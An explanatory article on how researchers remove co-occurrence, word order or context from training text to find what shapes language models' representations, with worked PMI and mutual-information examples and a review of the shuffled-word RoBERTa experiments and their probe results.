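# Removing co-occurrence from training data to find out what shapes a model's representations

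## Representations, co-occurrence and the idea of a data ablation

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words from a large body of text. Inside the network each word becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is the model's representation of the word. These vectors have structure. The twelve months lie roughly on a circle, historical years lie along a curve, and a simple calculation recovers a city's latitude and longitude from its vector (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*). Nobody programs this structure in, so it must come from the training text, the design of the network, or both. The text has many properties that might be responsible, including word order, word frequencies, habitual pairings and topics that run on for pages. To find out which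 of them matter, researchers can run a data ablation, in which they remove one property from the training text, train a new model on the result, and check whether the structure is still there.

### From text to vectors

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks or numbers. Tokenizers differ in where they cut. The one for Meta's Llama 3 models gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this tokenizer because that makes it easier to study how models represent numbers.

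A language model has one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. The network then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes a new vector for every position by drawing on the vectors at other positions. These new vectors are called hidden states. After a few layers, the two uses of "bank" have different vectors because the words around them differ. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many of the older experiments use, has twelve such layers in its base version, with 768 numbers per token in each. "Representation" covers both embeddings and hidden states, but a finding about one need not hold for the other.

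Training starts with random values for the network's parameters. In next-token training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and an optimizer adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that penalty, repeating the process over billions of tokens. Masked-word training, which produced BERT, hides some of the tokens in a passage and has the model predict them, so it can use the words on both sides of the gap. Neither training objective refers explicitly to grammar, geography or the calendar.

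### Linear probes

To find out whether a vector encodes some property, researchers usually train a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool in its present form. Researchers freeze the model, collect its vectors for a set of words, label each word with the property, and fit a classifier that can only take a weighted sum of the vector's entries. They then score the classifier on words that were not used to fit it. They keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might compute the property itself, and its success would then reveal little about the vectors.

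Fu and colleagues, for example, give a probe the embedding of a number and ask for the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit. They score it with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing comes out at 0 and perfection at 100%:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

With ten equally common digits, chance is 10%, so a probe that is right 55% of the time has a kappa of 50%.

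A probe's score can be misleadingly high or low. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which linear probes scored well even on random control tasks, because a classifier can fit even arbitrary labels in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A low score may only mean that the researcher probed for the wrong feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 case in which a network was trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a stone was black or white scored 62 to 75%, while probes for "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%.

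Even a sound positive result from a probe shows only that the information is present, and a network can carry information it never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. These worries are somewhat less pressing for a data ablation, because the researcher compares two models using the same probe, and whatever inflates one score will often inflate the other.

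### Why prediction puts related words together

The idea that a word's use reveals its meaning is older than neural networks. Linguists call it the distributional hypothesis and usually trace it to Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) retells Harris's 1954 example, in which "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, whereas those of "oculist" and "lawyer" overlap only in part. From this, one could work out which pair is closer in meaning without knowing what any of the words refers to. Harris wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren, 2008). Firth's more famous version is "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", and he counted the speakers, the objects around them and the whole social situation as part of that company.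 Harris, by contrast, wanted to describe language entirely from within, and a model trained on text alone has only the kind of context he had in mind.

Sahlgren distinguishes two ways words can be related. In "the wolf is hungry", "wolf" and "hungry" are related because they occur together. "Hungry" and "thirsty" are related because either could fill the same slot, even if no sentence ever contained both. Deleting every sentence that contains both words of a pair therefore removes the direct link between them but leaves their shared neighbours in place, so it is worth testing whether the circle of months survives such a deletion.

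A next-token model can reflect these patterns because of how it scores tokens. At its last step, it has a vector for the context so far and an output vector for each token in the vocabulary (some models reuse the embedding table for these). A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If "oculist" and "eye-doctor" follow the same contexts, both need high dot products with the same context vectors and low ones with the rest, and the easy way to achieve this is to give the two words similar vectors. The same reasoning applies to contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives a mathematical account in which contexts with similar sets of possible next words come to have vectors pointing in the same direction, however often each of those words follows.

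Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show this on a toy corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", each ending with a plant or an animal. After training, the plants were on one side of the space and the animals on the other, although neither group had been labelled. The explanation uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell holds a 1 if the word ever follows the context and a 0 otherwise. After centring, the main axes of variation in this table are also the main axes of the trained vectors. In the toy corpus, the leading axis separates plants from animals and the next separates mammals from other animals. Stronger axes emerge earlier in training. The proof idealizes the network by letting every context vector move freely, whereas a real network computes them all with the same weights.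 It also assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary.

### Measuring co-occurrence

"Occurring together" needs a number, and a raw count will not do, since "the" occurs near everything. Write $P_i$ for the marginal frequency of token $i$, the share of all tokens that it makes up whatever surrounds it. Write $P_{ij}$ for the joint frequency of $i$ and $j$, which measures how often the two appear within the same window of text. If the tokens had nothing to do with each other, the joint frequency would equal the product $P_i P_j$. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

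$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

It is zero for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, positive for a pair that co-occurs more often, and negative for a pair that co-occurs less often.

Church and Hanks applied the measure to word pairs in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* in 1990. In some 44 million words of news text from 1988, "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. By chance, "off" would appear shortly after "set" about 6 times. It did so 463 times, roughly 76 times as often, which gives a PMI of 6.2 using base-2 logarithms. "Set" followed by "in" was more common, with 795 cases, but its PMI is only 1.8 because "in" is such a frequent word. The PMI for "set" and "about" is slightly negative. Church and Hanks used a window of five words, and they point out that narrow windows pick up fixed phrases while wide ones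 pick up words that share a subject.

PMI belongs in this story because a well-known training method turns out to compute it. Word2vec, from 2013, learns a single vector per word, with no layers and no hidden states. In its most popular form it learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones, with $k$ fakes for every real pair, each made by drawing the second word at random according to its marginal frequency. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this leads. The best possible odds that a given pair is real are the number of times it really occurs divided by the number of times it turns up as a fake. For "set" and "off", with one fake per real pair, that is 463 to 6, the same ratio as before. The model expresses the logarithm of these odds as the dot product of a word vector $w$ and a context vector $c$, so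 at the optimum

$$w \cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

This is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair at once. With fewer dimensions, the method fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg trained 1,000-dimensional vectors on English Wikipedia and found that the objective ended between 6 and 7.4% away from its optimal value.

For word2vec, the geometry can therefore be calculated from the text by counting word pairs, forming the table of PMI values and extracting its main axes. Karkada and colleagues do this for months, years and places. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, do it for categories. Words that are close in a tree of concepts (owl, bird, animal, organism) co-occur more often than distant ones, and from this alone they predict that the leading axes will split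 the broad branches first and the finer ones afterwards. Word2vec vectors follow the prediction, and so do the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google language model. This is good evidence that pair counts could produce the geometry in a large model. It is harder to say whether they do, because Gemma could also learn from word order and long passages in the same text, and these may carry the same categories.

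### Comparing two training runs

A data ablation attacks that remaining doubt by changing the text. Let $D$ be the original training text and $D'$ a copy without the property under suspicion. Let $T$ be the complete recipe for training: the architecture, the optimizer, the number of tokens. Let $m$ be a measurement on the finished model, such as the score of a linear probe. The experiment compares

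$$m(T(D)) \quad \text{with} \quad m(T(D'))$$

and everything depends on $T$ and $m$ being the same on both sides. Fu and colleagues, for instance, hold fixed a transformer with about 300 million parameters, its optimizer and a budget of 10 billion tokens of web text, and vary only what they do to that text. If the alteration deletes material, the researcher has to keep the amount of training equal by some other means, or the second model may do worse merely because it had less to learn from.

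The definition of PMI suggests how one might remove co-occurrence from the data while keeping token frequencies. If tokens are replaced with random draws that don't depend on their context, $P_{ij}$ falls to $P_i P_j$ for the pairs involved, while each $P_i$ stays the same.

Raw vectors can't be compared directly between the two models. Two runs on identical text, from different random starting numbers, give vectors with entirely different entries, though the distances and angles between vectors within each run may be much alike. The comparison therefore has to use something like a probe score or the shape that a group of words makes, preferably averaged over several starts. Fu and colleagues use three. If the feature disappears from the second model, the removed property was necessary for it under that training recipe. If the feature survives, something else in the text was enough to produce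 it, though the removed property might have been enough too.

### Other methods and the questions they answer

Changing the input to a trained model takes much less compute than retraining it on altered data. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) scrambled sentences before giving them to a trained BERT and measured how much the hidden states changed. Shuffling single words distorted even the early layers, while shuffling longer, intact chunks mainly affected the deeper ones. This method shows what a trained model's representation of a sentence depends on, but not what the model needed during training to develop that dependence. Untrained networks showed no such pattern across the layers, so training must have produced it, but many properties of the training text could be responsible.

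A correlational study looks for statistics of the text that go along with features of the model. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2025 on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which relations between words that often co-occur, such as country and capital, had a linear representation, while relations between words that co-occur less often, such as company and chief executive, did not. This evidence is suggestive, and gathering it requires no retraining. But capitals also differ from chief executives in other ways, such as how seldom they change, and a correlation cannot show which difference matters. Nava and Wyart's precise match between pair counts and Gemma's vectors has the same limitation.

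Influence functions identify which training examples were responsible for a single prediction. They estimate, usually without retraining, how the prediction would change if one example had counted for slightly more or less. They are the right tool for tracing an odd answer back to a particular document. Fu and colleagues call their approach "structure attribution" to mark the contrast, because it traces a representation back to a property of the whole training text. For example, March tends to appear near April across a vast number of sentences, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

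## What each perturbation removes and what it keeps

Ideally, a data ablation removes one property of the training text and leaves the rest alone, but the properties overlap, so most edits disturb several at once. Shuffling the words in a sentence destroys their order but keeps the vocabulary, while deleting the sentence removes both. We can calculate what each edit does in a very small invented corpus.

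The corpus has 100 documents of four tokens each, in the pattern word, number, word, number. The second half of a document repeats the first, so one might read "year 1999 year 1999". The number of documents of each kind is as follows:

| | 1999 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **year** | 40 | 10 |
| **price** | 10 | 40 |

Both words are equally common, and so are both numbers. Someone who reads "year" and guesses 1999 will be right 80% of the time, and someone who has seen the first number knows the second for certain. Mutual information puts these two relationships on one scale. It is the average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs:

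$$I = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log_2 \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of documents that contain word $i$ and number $j$. If words and numbers were independent, each of the four combinations would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the documents. In fact two of them make up 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, so

$$I = 2 \times 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

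The two numbers in a document always match, and each of the two matching combinations occurs in half of the documents. Their mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely options.

### Shuffling

Shuffling reorders the tokens but keeps them all. How far a token can move determines what else is kept. If tokens stay inside their document, "year 1999 year 1999" may become "1999 year year 1999". The document still contains the same words and numbers, so it loses only their order, and the 0.278 bits and the 1 bit are both intact. In the original corpus, a number always follows "year". After shuffling, a model that reads "year" as the first token should assign a probability of only 2/3 to a number coming next, because the remaining tokens are one word and two numbers.

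Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words within each sentence. They drew one random order per sentence, to keep the corpus about the same size, and required every word to leave its original position. A two-word sentence can therefore only be reversed, so "thank you" always becomes "you thank", and its order is as predictable as before.

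A milder version moves n-grams, which are runs of $n$ neighbouring words, as single units. For a six-word sentence and $n = 4$, Sinha and colleagues' procedure picks a run of four words, joins them, and shuffles that unit with the two remaining words. Larger values of $n$ keep more local order, so comparing models trained with different $n$ shows how much local order matters. In the invented corpus, cutting each document into pairs from the start and shuffling the pairs changes nothing, because the two pairs are identical. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) includes a version that keeps noun phrases whole, because the number of noun phrases around a verb is a clue to the verb's meaning.

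Many other units can be shuffled. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) shows the same two sentences about a company director in half a dozen orders. Shuffling only within each run of three words gives "Vinken, Pierre 61 will old, years the board join", which breaks up most of the grammar but roughly keeps the order of the sentence. Shuffling whole sentences keeps the grammar and disrupts only how one sentence follows from another.

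Shuffling tokens across the whole corpus also removes co-occurrence. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) did this with 100,000 sentences, keeping the original sentence lengths. In the invented corpus, each of the four tokens would still occur exactly 100 times, but a document could now read "5 price 5 year", and no token would help predict another except by chance. If the shuffling happens before the tokenizer splits words into pieces, the pieces of each word stay in order.

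### Resampling and replacement within a word class

Marginal resampling replaces each chosen token with an independent draw from the marginal distribution. It resembles shuffling tokens across the corpus, except that it preserves token counts only on average rather than exactly. Sinha and colleagues built an entire corpus this way, the same size as the original. They treated named entities as single items, so the words of a multi-word name still appear together and in order.

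Fu and colleagues resample only the numbers and leave the surrounding text unchanged. In the invented corpus, this amounts to tossing a coin for each of the 200 number positions, which produces documents such as "year 5 year 1999". Each combination of word and number now has an expected frequency of 0.25, as does each combination of first and second number. At those frequencies, both kinds of mutual information are zero. The frequencies in an actual draw of 100 documents will differ slightly, and because mutual information can't be negative, the measured value for the word and the first number will average about 0.007 bits. In a corpus of billions of tokens, this effect is negligible for common tokens, but rare tokens can still be associated by chance.

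The alternation of words and numbers survives here because only numbers replace numbers. If replacements were drawn from all four tokens, "price" could appear where a number belongs, and the alternation would be lost too. Drawing replacements from the same class therefore removes the co-occurrence of particular tokens while keeping the grammatical frame.

Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to parts of speech. They keep the main verb of each sentence and replace the surrounding nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and any verbs in subordinate clauses, with words of the same class, sampled by frequency. "You can eat your supper when it's cooked" becomes "you can eat your one when it's built". "Eat" still has an object, but the object is no longer "supper". The amount of text stays the same. Some co-occurrence remains because words like "your" and "when" stay in place. Token frequencies are preserved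 only roughly. A verb that occurs mostly in subordinate clauses would become rarer, because verbs sampled from the whole class replace it there.

### Swapping

Swapping replaces a run of tokens with a run from another document. The run keeps its internal order and associations but loses its association with the surrounding text. In the invented corpus, the pair (1999, 1999) might move from a "year" document to a "price" document. If every document receives a pair from a randomly chosen document, "year" no longer predicts 1999, and the mutual information between word and number falls to zero, apart from chance. The two numbers still match, so they share 1 bit of mutual information. Comparing swapping with marginal resampling isolates the effect of the association between the numbers, because the text is equally uninformative about the numbers in both.

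This works only if the two numbers in a pair stay together. If all the numbers in the corpus are joined into one long stream and slices of two are cut from it at random points, half of the slices will contain numbers from two different documents. The two numbers in a slice will then match 75% of the time instead of always, and the information they share will fall from 1 bit to about 0.19. Fu and colleagues take slices from such a stream, though the loss is smaller when documents contain many numbers and the slices are long.

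The choice of donor document also affects what a replacement removes. In one condition, O'Connor and Andreas replace 512 tokens of context with the 512 tokens that came before them in the same source. The replacement has different details but usually the same topic, so a model can still pick up vocabulary and style from it. A donor document chosen at random would remove those cues too.

### Context truncation and packing limits

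Unlike the perturbations described so far, context truncation doesn't rewrite the text, but limits how much of it the model can process at once. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes how developers ordinarily cut the tokenized corpus into sequences of fixed length, typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and may fill an incomplete last sequence with tokens from another document. Truncation therefore lowers a limit that the "original" model in a data ablation already has.

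The simplest way to truncate is to cut each sequence into windows of $L$ tokens that don't overlap. The first token of a window then has nothing before it, the second has one token, and the last has $L - 1$. The mean left context is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (L-1)}{L} = \frac{L-1}{2}$$

The average context is 511.5 tokens for a window of 1,024 tokens, 31.5 for a window of 64, and half a token for a window of 2. With $L = 2$, half of all predictions have no context, and the model can do no better on them than use the marginal distribution. The cuts also separate half of all neighbouring tokens at this length. Two tokens that are $d$ places apart fall in the same window with probability $(L-d)/L$, so with 64-token windows, tokens 16 places apart stay together three times out of four.

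Fu and colleagues use windows that don't overlap. These give tokens half as much context on average as a sliding window, in which every token sees the $L-1$ tokens before it, and they separate some neighbouring tokens. The shortest setting, $L = 2$, is therefore harsher than always letting the model see the previous word. O'Connor and Andreas have the same problem when measuring the value of long context, because most tokens in a pre-cut sequence have less than the full amount. For their long-range measurements, they therefore score only tokens that come late enough in the sequence.

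In the invented corpus, windows of two tokens cut every document into "year 1999" and "year 1999". The model can still learn the 0.278 bits of mutual information between word and number, but it can't use the first number to predict the second. It also can't predict the words from context, because each word comes first in its window. If the cuts fell one token later, the middle window would pair a number with the word after it, and the model would learn to predict words from numbers instead.

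A packing limit caps how many tokens of one kind can attend to one another. A limit of one number per segment cuts the invented documents in the same place as before, so the model again keeps the 0.278 bits and loses access to the 1 bit. Both numbers remain in the document, so counting pairs in the text would still recover that bit, but no training prediction can use them together. Fu and colleagues, for instance, change only the attention mask, the rule for which earlier positions the model can use.

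In ordinary text the two methods diverge, because a segment with a single number may contain hundreds of words. How much context remains depends on where the numbers are. *Dataset Decomposition* (2024) gives the mean left context for segments of unequal lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$:

$$\frac{\sum_i l_i(l_i - 1)}{2\sum_i l_i}$$

If a 1,024-token sequence contains 16 evenly spaced numbers, a limit of one number per segment cuts it into 16 segments of about 64 tokens. The mean context is then 31.5 tokens, the same as with 64-token windows. If 15 of the numbers instead sit close together in a table, each in a segment of 4 tokens, and the last number's segment has the remaining 964 tokens, the mean rises to 453 tokens, even though 15 of the 16 numbers have at most three tokens before them. If a model trained on such segments represents numbers poorly, the cause may be the loss of the other numbers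 or the loss of nearby text, and the average context length isn't enough to tell which.

### Deleting sentences that contain a pair

Deletion targets particular pairs of words. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) took relations such as "capital of" and, for each one, removed every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal". This also removes whatever else those sentences contained and makes both words rarer. To keep the words' frequencies about the same, they made a second version of the corpus in which they replaced each deleted sentence with two from a held-back part of the collection, one containing each word.

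A stricter version removes every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, even if they are not a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "France". For opposites such as "before" and "after" or "above" and "below", deleting only the sentences that contain a pair removed 1.6 million sentences, while the stricter version removed 42 million, about 40% of the corpus. A model trained on what remains differs from the original in much more than its exposure to opposites, unless the researcher adds other text to replace what was removed.

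This table compares the perturbations when each is applied without compensation. "Hidden" means the property is still in the text but the model cannot use it.

| Perturbation | Token frequencies | Order | Pairs within a document | Long-range dependence | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within a sentence | Exact | Lost inside sentences | Kept | Kept between sentences | Same |
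| Shuffling by n-grams within a sentence | Exact | Kept inside each n-gram | Kept | Kept between sentences | Same |
| Shuffling across the corpus | Exact | Lost | Lost | Lost | Same |
| Marginal resampling of chosen tokens | Kept on average | Lost among the chosen tokens | Lost if they involve a chosen token | Lost for the chosen tokens | Same |
| Swapping runs | Kept on average | Kept inside the run and in the surrounding text | Kept inside the run, lost between run and text | Same as for pairs | Same |
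| Replacement within a part of speech | Roughly kept | Grammatical pattern kept | Lost if they involve a replaced word | Lost for the replaced words | Same |
| Deleting sentences with a pair | Lower for both words | Kept in the remaining sentences | Target pair gone within sentences, may remain across them | Mostly kept, with gaps | Less |
| Context truncation | Exact | Kept inside windows | Hidden across windows | Hidden beyond the window | Same, with less context per token |
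| Packing limit | Exact | Kept inside segments | Hidden across segments | Hidden across segments | Same, with less context per token |

### Why deletion differs from independence

It is tempting to think that deleting every sentence with a pair makes the two words unrelated. In fact it makes them strongly related, in the negative direction. Unrelated words still meet by accident. To make "set" and "off" independent in Church and Hanks's news text, one would have to leave about 6 of their 463 meetings in place, as many as chance predicts. Deletion leaves none, and the two operations put PMI at very different values:

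$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{PMI} = \log 1 = 0, \qquad P_{ij} \to 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{PMI} \to -\infty$$

In the invented corpus, deleting the 40 documents with "year" and 1999 leaves 60. "Year" now occurs in 10 of them, always with 5, so it perfectly predicts the number. The mutual information between word and number falls from 0.278 to 0.048 bits, but not to zero, because independence would require one or two documents with "year" and 1999. If the other common pair, "price" and 5, is also deleted, only 20 documents remain. In these, the original association is reversed and perfect, with "year" always occurring with 5 and "price" with 1999, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

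Researchers who calculate word vectors directly from a table of pair statistics can avoid this, because they can edit the table instead of the text. Karkada and colleagues write in their abstract of removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment itself they set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which is independence. The difference is visible in the quantity they factorize, a bounded relative of PMI:

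$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

This value is 0 when the two words occur independently and −2, the lowest possible value, when they never occur together. The edited table also may not match any possible text. For example, changing the share for "year" and 1999 from 0.4 to 0.25 without adjusting the other three makes the shares add up to 0.85 instead of 1. This mismatch is minor for twelve months in a vocabulary of 25,000 words, because the edit changes only 144 of 625 million entries.

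Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, make the same substitution in their theory. They set out to explain the effects of actually deleting sentences, but represent the deletion by giving the affected pairs a PMI of zero. Actual deletion would give those pairs a PMI of minus infinity, which has to be replaced with a finite value before the table can be factorized. When they calculate PMI from Wikipedia elsewhere in the paper, they add 0.01 to the ratio before taking the logarithm, which would give an absent pair a value of about −4.6. *What the Vec?* (2018) uses −1 for missing values. When a method fits the table by least squares, an entry of −4.6 affects the vectors much more than an entry of −1, so the choice of value partly determines how severe the deletion is.

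Setting the entries to zero tests whether other words can produce the circle of months when the months provide no direct information about one another. Deleting the co-occurrences from the text itself is a harder test, because March and April then appear together less often than chance would predict, and the remaining words have to outweigh that evidence.

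## Word order: models trained on shuffled sentences

Shuffling the words within each training sentence can show whether a model needs word order or only the right words together. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues used this method to address a disagreement about BERT. Some researchers believed that BERT had rediscovered the stages of a traditional language-processing system, which identifies parts of speech, then grammar, then meaning. Another explanation was that BERT was word2vec on a larger scale and had mostly learned which words occur together. English grammar relies heavily on word order, so a model whose success depends on grammar should do much worse if it never sees a normal sentence during training.

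### Seven versions of one model

All six models were the 125-million-parameter base version of RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT. The original training text was 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia articles. One model trained on this text unchanged, and four trained on versions with single words or runs of two, three or four words shuffled. The sixth, the frequency-only model, trained on words drawn at random according to how often they appear in the original text.

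For the seventh model, Sinha and colleagues kept the sentences in their natural order but removed the network's position embeddings. A transformer like RoBERTa processes all the tokens of a passage at once. It represents a token's position only by adding a second vector, the position embedding, to the token's own embedding. Each position has its own vector, which is learned during training. Without these vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input, so the seventh model could not use word order.

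Each training run took 64 GPUs for up to three days, and each version had three runs from different random starts.

### Results on language-understanding benchmarks

To score the models, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on labelled examples for each task, with the words in normal order. Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They also used PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, as "a flight from Paris to Rome" differs from "a flight from Rome to Paris". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for a network with no pretraining.

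| Task | Natural order | Four-word runs shuffled | Single words shuffled | No position embeddings | Word frequencies only | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
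| RTE (the same, with other data) | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 89.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrases with swapped words) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The model trained on shuffled words is on average only 3.3 points behind the one trained on normal text. A network with no pretraining (last column) already gets 81.5% on QQP, so the gap is more informative when compared with what pretraining adds. Averaged over the seven tasks, normal pretraining adds 21.4 points. Pretraining on shuffled sentences adds 18.0, or 84% of that gain, while pretraining on word frequencies alone adds 2.7, or 13%. Most of pretraining's benefit on these tasks therefore doesn't require natural word order, provided that the right words appear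 together in sentences.

An eighth task, CoLA, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its score is a correlation instead of a percentage, and the averages leave it out. The normal model scored 52 and the word-shuffled model 31, but the normal model's standard deviation across runs was 21, so this difference is hard to interpret.

PAWS requires word order, yet the model trained on word-shuffled sentences scored 89.7% on it. The model could have learned about order during fine-tuning. To check, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, while still testing on normal sentences. The word-shuffled model's score on PAWS fell from 89.7% to 73.3%, and the normal model's from 94.5% to 72.0%. Both models had evidently learned much of what PAWS requires about word order from fine-tuning. On QNLI, the normal model dropped only from 92.5% to 89.3%, which suggests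 that the task can mostly be solved from the words alone.

The model pretrained on natural word order still learned every task faster than the shuffled models when there were few labelled examples, sometimes as few as 64. The gap was especially large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. With enough labelled data, the shuffled models closed most of the gap.

### Probes for grammar

Sinha and colleagues also looked for grammar in the representations themselves. In one test, they used a probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it belongs to. In "the old dog barked", "the" and "old" attach to "dog", and "dog" attaches to "barked". On a collection of web text, a small neural network probe attached 80.4% of words correctly from the normal model's vectors and 69.3% from the word-shuffled model's.

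The shuffled model's score is weak evidence that it learned much grammar, because the frequency-only model scored 74.2% with no opportunity to learn which words belong together. The probe had trained on 12,543 sentences with their correct trees, and it must have learned much of the grammar from them. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a full-strength parser, the normal, word-shuffled and frequency-only models scored 90.9, 91.2 and 90.5%, so the differences in their training data made little difference to the scores.

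Tests that did not involve training a probe gave a different result. In one, the researchers hid the verb in a sentence such as "the letters from my aunt are on the table" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "are" and "is". Knowing only which words go together helps little here, because "aunt" fits "is" as well as "letters" fits "are". The normal model gave the correct verb the higher probability in 91% of cases and the word-shuffled model did so in 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when the shuffled model was right, the two probabilities were nearly equal. In sentences with one distracting noun, the normal model rated the correct verb 25 percentage points more probable than the wrong one on average, and the shuffled model 0.08 points.

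This comparison is somewhat unfair to the shuffled model, which had not been given a normal sentence before the test. But a simple probe trained to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped gave a similar result. It scored 82% on the normal model's vectors, 58% on the word-shuffled model's and 57% on the frequency-only model's. It scored 75% on the vectors of a model trained on shuffled text that kept runs of two words intact.

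Sinha and colleagues concluded that the success of masked-word training comes largely from "higher-order" co-occurrence, the association among whole sets of words in a sentence, not just pairs. They also acknowledged that the benchmarks and probes may be too easy to reveal what the shuffled models lack.

### Natural order inside the shuffled models

Puzzlingly, the word-shuffled model did much better than the model without position embeddings, although neither should have benefited from natural word order. Part of the reason could be that the model without position embeddings processed passages of up to 512 tokens with no information about which words shared a sentence. Sinha and colleagues therefore trained another model on words shuffled across stretches of 512 tokens, which gave it roughly the same disadvantage. It scored 85.0% on QNLI, below the 89.1% for shuffling within sentences but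 well above the 77.6% without position embeddings. Position embeddings therefore still helped, even though the shuffling had supposedly removed the text's order.

Ravishankar and colleagues addressed this puzzle in their 2022 reply. They ran normal sentences through the trained models, without fine-tuning, and trained linear probes on the last layer. One probe took the vectors of two words and predicted which word came first. Another predicted a word's position in the sentence and was scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that it accounts for.

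| Model | Which word comes first? | Position in the sentence ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 80–82% | 0.68 |
| Single words shuffled | 65–72% | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50–53% | 0.03 |

The ranges cover training sets of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. Ravishankar and colleagues take the scores to mean that the shuffled model retains substantial information about natural word order. This is true in a limited sense, because the probed sentences were in normal order and their position embeddings were part of the input. A model could do well by passing the positions through its layers, without having learned anything about English. An untrained network with random position embeddings might also succeed to some extent, but the comparison doesn't include one.

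The position embeddings are better evidence. They start as random numbers, and training would not arrange them in a pattern if the order of the training text were pure noise. Yet in the full-size shuffled models, nearby positions have similar vectors, and the similarity depends on how far apart two positions are. The word-shuffled model also tends to attend to neighbouring tokens, starting in its first layer. So even in the shuffled text, information about which tokens are next to each other must have been useful during training.

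### How order leaks through a shuffle

One leak of order information comes from the tokenizer. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and then split them into subword tokens. If the tokenizer cuts "moonflowers" into "moon", "flow" and "ers", these tokens stay together and in order wherever the shuffle puts the word. When training hides "flow", the best clues are the tokens just before and after it. Training therefore favours position embeddings that let the network work out which tokens are adjacent. The network can then use this ability in fine-tuning, where adjacent tokens are often words that belong together.

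To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller models, with one attention head per layer and a twelfth of RoBERTa's width, on 100,000 sentences from books. When they shuffled each sentence before splitting its words into tokens, the position embeddings had a banded pattern like that of the full-size models. Shuffling after the split removed the bands but left some structure.

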